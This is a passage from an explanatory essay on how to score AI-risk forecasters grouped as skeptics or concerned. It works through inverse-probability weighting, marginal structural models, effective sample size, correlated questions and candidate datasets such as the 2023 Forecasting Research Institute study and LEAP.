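Arguments are harder to score than models because many of them imply no particular observation. In the 2023 study, skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. Either idea could be sound and still imply nothing about 2028. A scorer would have to get each idea's defenders to agree in advance on what it predicts, and some might reasonably refuse.

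Someone still has to decide which documents represent the skeptics, which is a version of the membership problem. But this method is the most practical for public debate, where few people have answered repeated surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that influential models be systematically compared with outcomes by institutions independent of the organizations whose futures the models predict. The *AI 2027* team has been unusually open in grading its own scenario, but self-grading doesn't meet that standard.

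### Inverse-probability weighting

The camps may differ in ways that affect their errors but are unrelated to their views of risk. Inverse-probability weighting reduces these differences in the analysis by giving more weight to people who are unusual in their camp.

Suppose there are eight skeptics and eight concerned people, and only technical knowledge affects their errors. Technical people's errors average −10 points in both camps, and everyone else's average −30.

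| | Technical | Nontechnical | Plain average error | Weighted average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 2 | 6 | −25 | −20 |
| Concerned | 6 | 2 | −15 | −20 |

The skeptics look more complacent in the plain averages, but weighting for technical background removes the gap. Two of the eight technical people are skeptics, so a technical person has a 1 in 4 chance of being one, and each technical skeptic gets a weight of 4. A nontechnical person has a 3 in 4 chance of being a skeptic, so each nontechnical skeptic gets a weight of 4/3. The two technical skeptics now count as eight people, and so do the six nontechnical ones. The skeptics' weighted average is −20, and the same procedure gives −20 for the concerned camp.

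*Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) describes the weights as making copies of people. Someone with a weight of 4 contributes four copies to an imaginary population where the recorded factor no longer predicts which group a person belongs to.

The skeptics' forecasts were still too low by 25 points on average, and that figure is the right measure of how they did. The weighted result instead measures whether they did worse than concerned people with similar knowledge.

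The same idea can help with dropout. *Teaching Missing Data Methodology to Undergraduates Using a Group-Based Project* uses an example of six people, two of them with missing ages. One of the two is a female graduate, so the students pair her with another female graduate whose age they know, and count the known age twice. A scorer could likewise let a forecaster who stayed in a study stand in for one who left. This assumes that people with the same profession and similar earlier forecasts would have had similar errors.

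Weighting can reduce the information a sample provides, because a few people can dominate the result. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the eight skeptics it is 16² ÷ 42.7, or 6, so they provide about as much information as six equally weighted people.

The loss of effective sample size can be much larger in real data. In *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization*, a study of medical records, weighting reduced 4,608 records for one heart marker to an effective sample of 1,363 and raised the estimated rate of positive results from 8.0% to 11.1%. Capping the most extreme weights lowered the rate to 8.6%, so most of the adjustment had depended on a small number of records.

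### When errors change the camp and the camp changes the errors

Technical knowledge is fairly stable, but camp membership and forecast errors can affect each other. A badly wrong forecast can lead a skeptic to join the concerned camp. Joining may then change what that person reads and whom they trust, which changes their next forecasts. The errors in those forecasts may affect whether they stay.

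Ordinary adjustment can't handle a loop in which past errors affect who switches camps and camps affect later errors. If the scorer ignores past errors, people who switched after a large error will differ from those who stayed in ways that their new camp didn't cause. But comparing only people with the same past errors hides any effect that an earlier camp had by changing those errors.

Robins and colleagues developed marginal structural models for the same problem in medicine. Doctors were more likely to give the HIV drug zidovudine to men with low counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. These men were also more likely to die, and the drug affected their later CD4 counts.

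Hernán, Brumback and Robins applied the method to 2,178 men in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine* (2000). In the raw data, men taking the drug died at 3.6 times the rate of the others. Adjusting for the men's health at the start reduced the ratio to 2.3, which still made the drug look harmful. After the researchers weighted the men to allow for changes in health over time, the ratio was 0.7, suggesting that the drug saved lives.

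For forecasters, the weight in each round would be:

chance of the person's label, given their past labels ÷ chance of that label, given their past labels, past errors and other recorded factors

The scorer multiplies these weights across all the rounds. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) gives the calculation for two rounds. *Estimating long‐term treatment effects in observational data* describes a version in which a patient's earlier outcomes help predict their next treatment, much as a forecaster's earlier errors may help predict their next camp.

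Suppose the first round badly surprises five of ten skeptics. Four of those five switch camps, as does one of the five who weren't surprised.

| | Number who stay | Error in round two if they stay | Number who switch | Error in round two if they switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprised | 1 | 0 | 4 | +10 |
| Not surprised | 4 | −20 | 1 | −10 |

Switching raises a person's error by ten points in both rows. But the plain average error is −16 for those who stay and +6 for those who switch. This gap is 22 points instead of ten because most of the switchers had been surprised and were already forecasting higher.

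Half of the skeptics stay, but only a fifth of the surprised ones do, so the one surprised person who stays gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. The four unsurprised people who stay get 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 each. Surprised and unsurprised people now count equally, and the average for those who stay becomes −10. The same calculation gives zero for the switchers, so the gap is ten points, which is the true effect of switching.

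A marginal structural model extends this to many rounds. It estimates what the whole group's average error would have been if everyone had followed a particular sequence of labels, such as skeptic in every round.

The estimate assumes that the scorer has recorded everything that affects both switching and later errors. Robins and colleagues call this assumption untestable, and it is hard to meet for AI forecasters, since a private conversation or a new job could affect both. *Adjusting for Unmeasured Confounding in Marginal Structural Models with Propensity-Score Fixed Effects* (2021) proposes a way to adjust for unrecorded differences between people, but only those that stay constant over time.

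People with any history must also have some chance of being in either camp, a condition called positivity. A skeptic who has written three books against AI doom may have almost no chance of switching. *A review and evaluation of standard methods to handle missing data* (2019) notes that the usual framework also assumes one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. The equivalent assumption is probably false for forecasters, because those in the 2023 study said they would change their estimates if their peers did.

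Small samples make the problem worse. In the ten-skeptic example, everything the scorer knows about surprised people who stay comes from one person. The weights also multiply, so someone who stayed through three such surprises would have a weight of about 16.

Spreafico (2025), in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, tested the method on simulated studies of 50 to 1,000 people. In one severe case with 500 people, 95% of them always got the treatment when their health was poor. For one effect with a true value of −0.99, the estimates averaged −0.97 over 1,000 simulated studies, but their standard deviation was also 0.97, so a single study could easily have given the wrong sign. Capping the weights at the 5th and 95th percentiles reduced the standard deviation to 0.66 but moved the average estimate to −0.82.

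Only one of the 22 people in the 2023 study crossed a recruitment threshold, so fitting such a model to that group would be pointless. No AI study yet has the records needed to fit one.

### Many questions, few independent tests

A camp's score can be based on dozens of questions and still provide little evidence, because the same advances in language models can settle many of them, as with the tournament's four AI outcomes. Someone who failed to foresee those advances could get many questions wrong because of what is close to a single mistake.

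If the errors on *n* questions are equally variable and any two of them have a correlation of *r*, the average is about as informative as this many independent questions:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Twenty questions whose answers have a correlation (*r*) of 0.5 with one another give about as much information as 1.9 independent questions, or 4.2 if the correlation is 0.2. Adding more questions with the same correlation hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent questions can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, which is 2 in the first case and 5 in the second.

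Correlation between a camp's errors can change the verdict on whether it is biased. For example, a camp might have an average error of −0.20 over 20 questions, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the errors are independent, the standard error is 0.09, so the average is more than two standard errors from zero, which is fairly good evidence of bias. If the correlation between errors is 0.5, the standard error is 0.29, and an unbiased camp could easily have got the same result.

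Nobody knows how strongly the outcomes of AI questions are correlated. The Forecasting Research Institute says this about its own 2023 questions, and adds that evidence of power-seeking in AI systems would be more likely in a world where AI can write and deploy other AI. One cautious approach is to group the questions by what drives them, average the errors within each group, and treat each group as a single test. A scorer should also look for questions on different subjects, such as laws, accidents, employment and public opinion, although a big enough advance in AI could affect all of these.

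Treating repeated forecasts by the same person as independent can also overstate the evidence. Hernán and colleagues had 143,194 monthly observations of 2,178 men. In one version of the analysis, software that treated the weighted observations as independent gave a range of 0.71 to 0.80 for the death-rate ratio, which looked like strong evidence that the drug worked. The valid range was 0.54 to 1.05, which includes 1, the ratio that means no effect.

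### Three objections

When camps are based on public reputation, it is usually more useful to score individuals' forecasts instead. Without dated labels or a list of members, a scorer can't tell whose errors to average for each camp.

A group can still have a measurable bias when its members come and go. Capistrán and Timmermann adjusted the average forecast of a changing panel of economists for its past bias, and found evidence that this improved on the plain average for about half of 14 economic variables. A similar adjustment might help a reader who meets an unfamiliar skeptic. The skeptic's risk estimate is usually a better basis for the adjustment than a camp label. When people have given estimates, there is little reason to sort them into camps by a threshold, except to answer someone else's claim about "the skeptics".

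Starting labels become outdated when people go on to make new forecasts. To address this, the scorer can start a new group each year with everyone who is a skeptic that year, and score the forecasts they make over the next 12 months. People can then drop out of the group one year and rejoin in a later one without changing the earlier results.

Under the label at forecast date, a person who corrects an old mistake already gets credit for the correction, because the later forecast gets its own score. Keeping the mistake on record may still seem unfair to someone who was honest enough to correct it, but erasing it would reward the person twice and hide how the original view turned out.

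A revision also improves a forecast only if it moves toward the actual outcome. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks the dated predictions of some well-known people. During 2025, only one of them, Benjamin Todd, moved his date earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their date moved it earlier. A person who followed the crowd both times would have seemed open-minded but might have ended up back at their original date.

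### Which existing data could support the test

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the field's lack of resolved forecasts as a problem. A few datasets could still support parts of the test now if their owners analyzed the individual answers.

The quickest way to start would be with the AI Digest survey that Epoch AI analyzed, because it recorded participants' views of the risk and its known results include errors in both directions. But only about a hundred participants put the risk at 10% or less, and probably far fewer were firm skeptics.

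The 2022 tournament included a wider range of opinion and recorded risk estimates before ChatGPT was released. More of its questions resolve in 2030, including some on computer research spending, employment and the software industry's share of the US economy. With these questions, the AI outcomes would depend less on test scores. Eleven of its participants gave risk estimates again later, as the skeptics in the 2023 study, but the organizers would have to ask most of the others for new ones.

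Most of the 2023 study's own questions also resolve in 2030. They are unusually relevant because the participants chose them for their bearing on catastrophe. But each group had 11 people, so one unusual forecaster can shift a group's average a long way. The median skeptic also spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31, so a difference in the groups' errors might reflect how hard they worked.

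LEAP, with its hundreds of members, is the best candidate for the full test. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to continue it every month through 2028, track accuracy, and look for schools of thought among the experts. If the organizers repeated the ninth round's question about AI-caused catastrophe every year, alongside forecasts that resolve within 12 months, they would have a dated risk estimate to go with each set of forecasting errors. They would also need to keep surveying people who leave the panel, at least about the risk.
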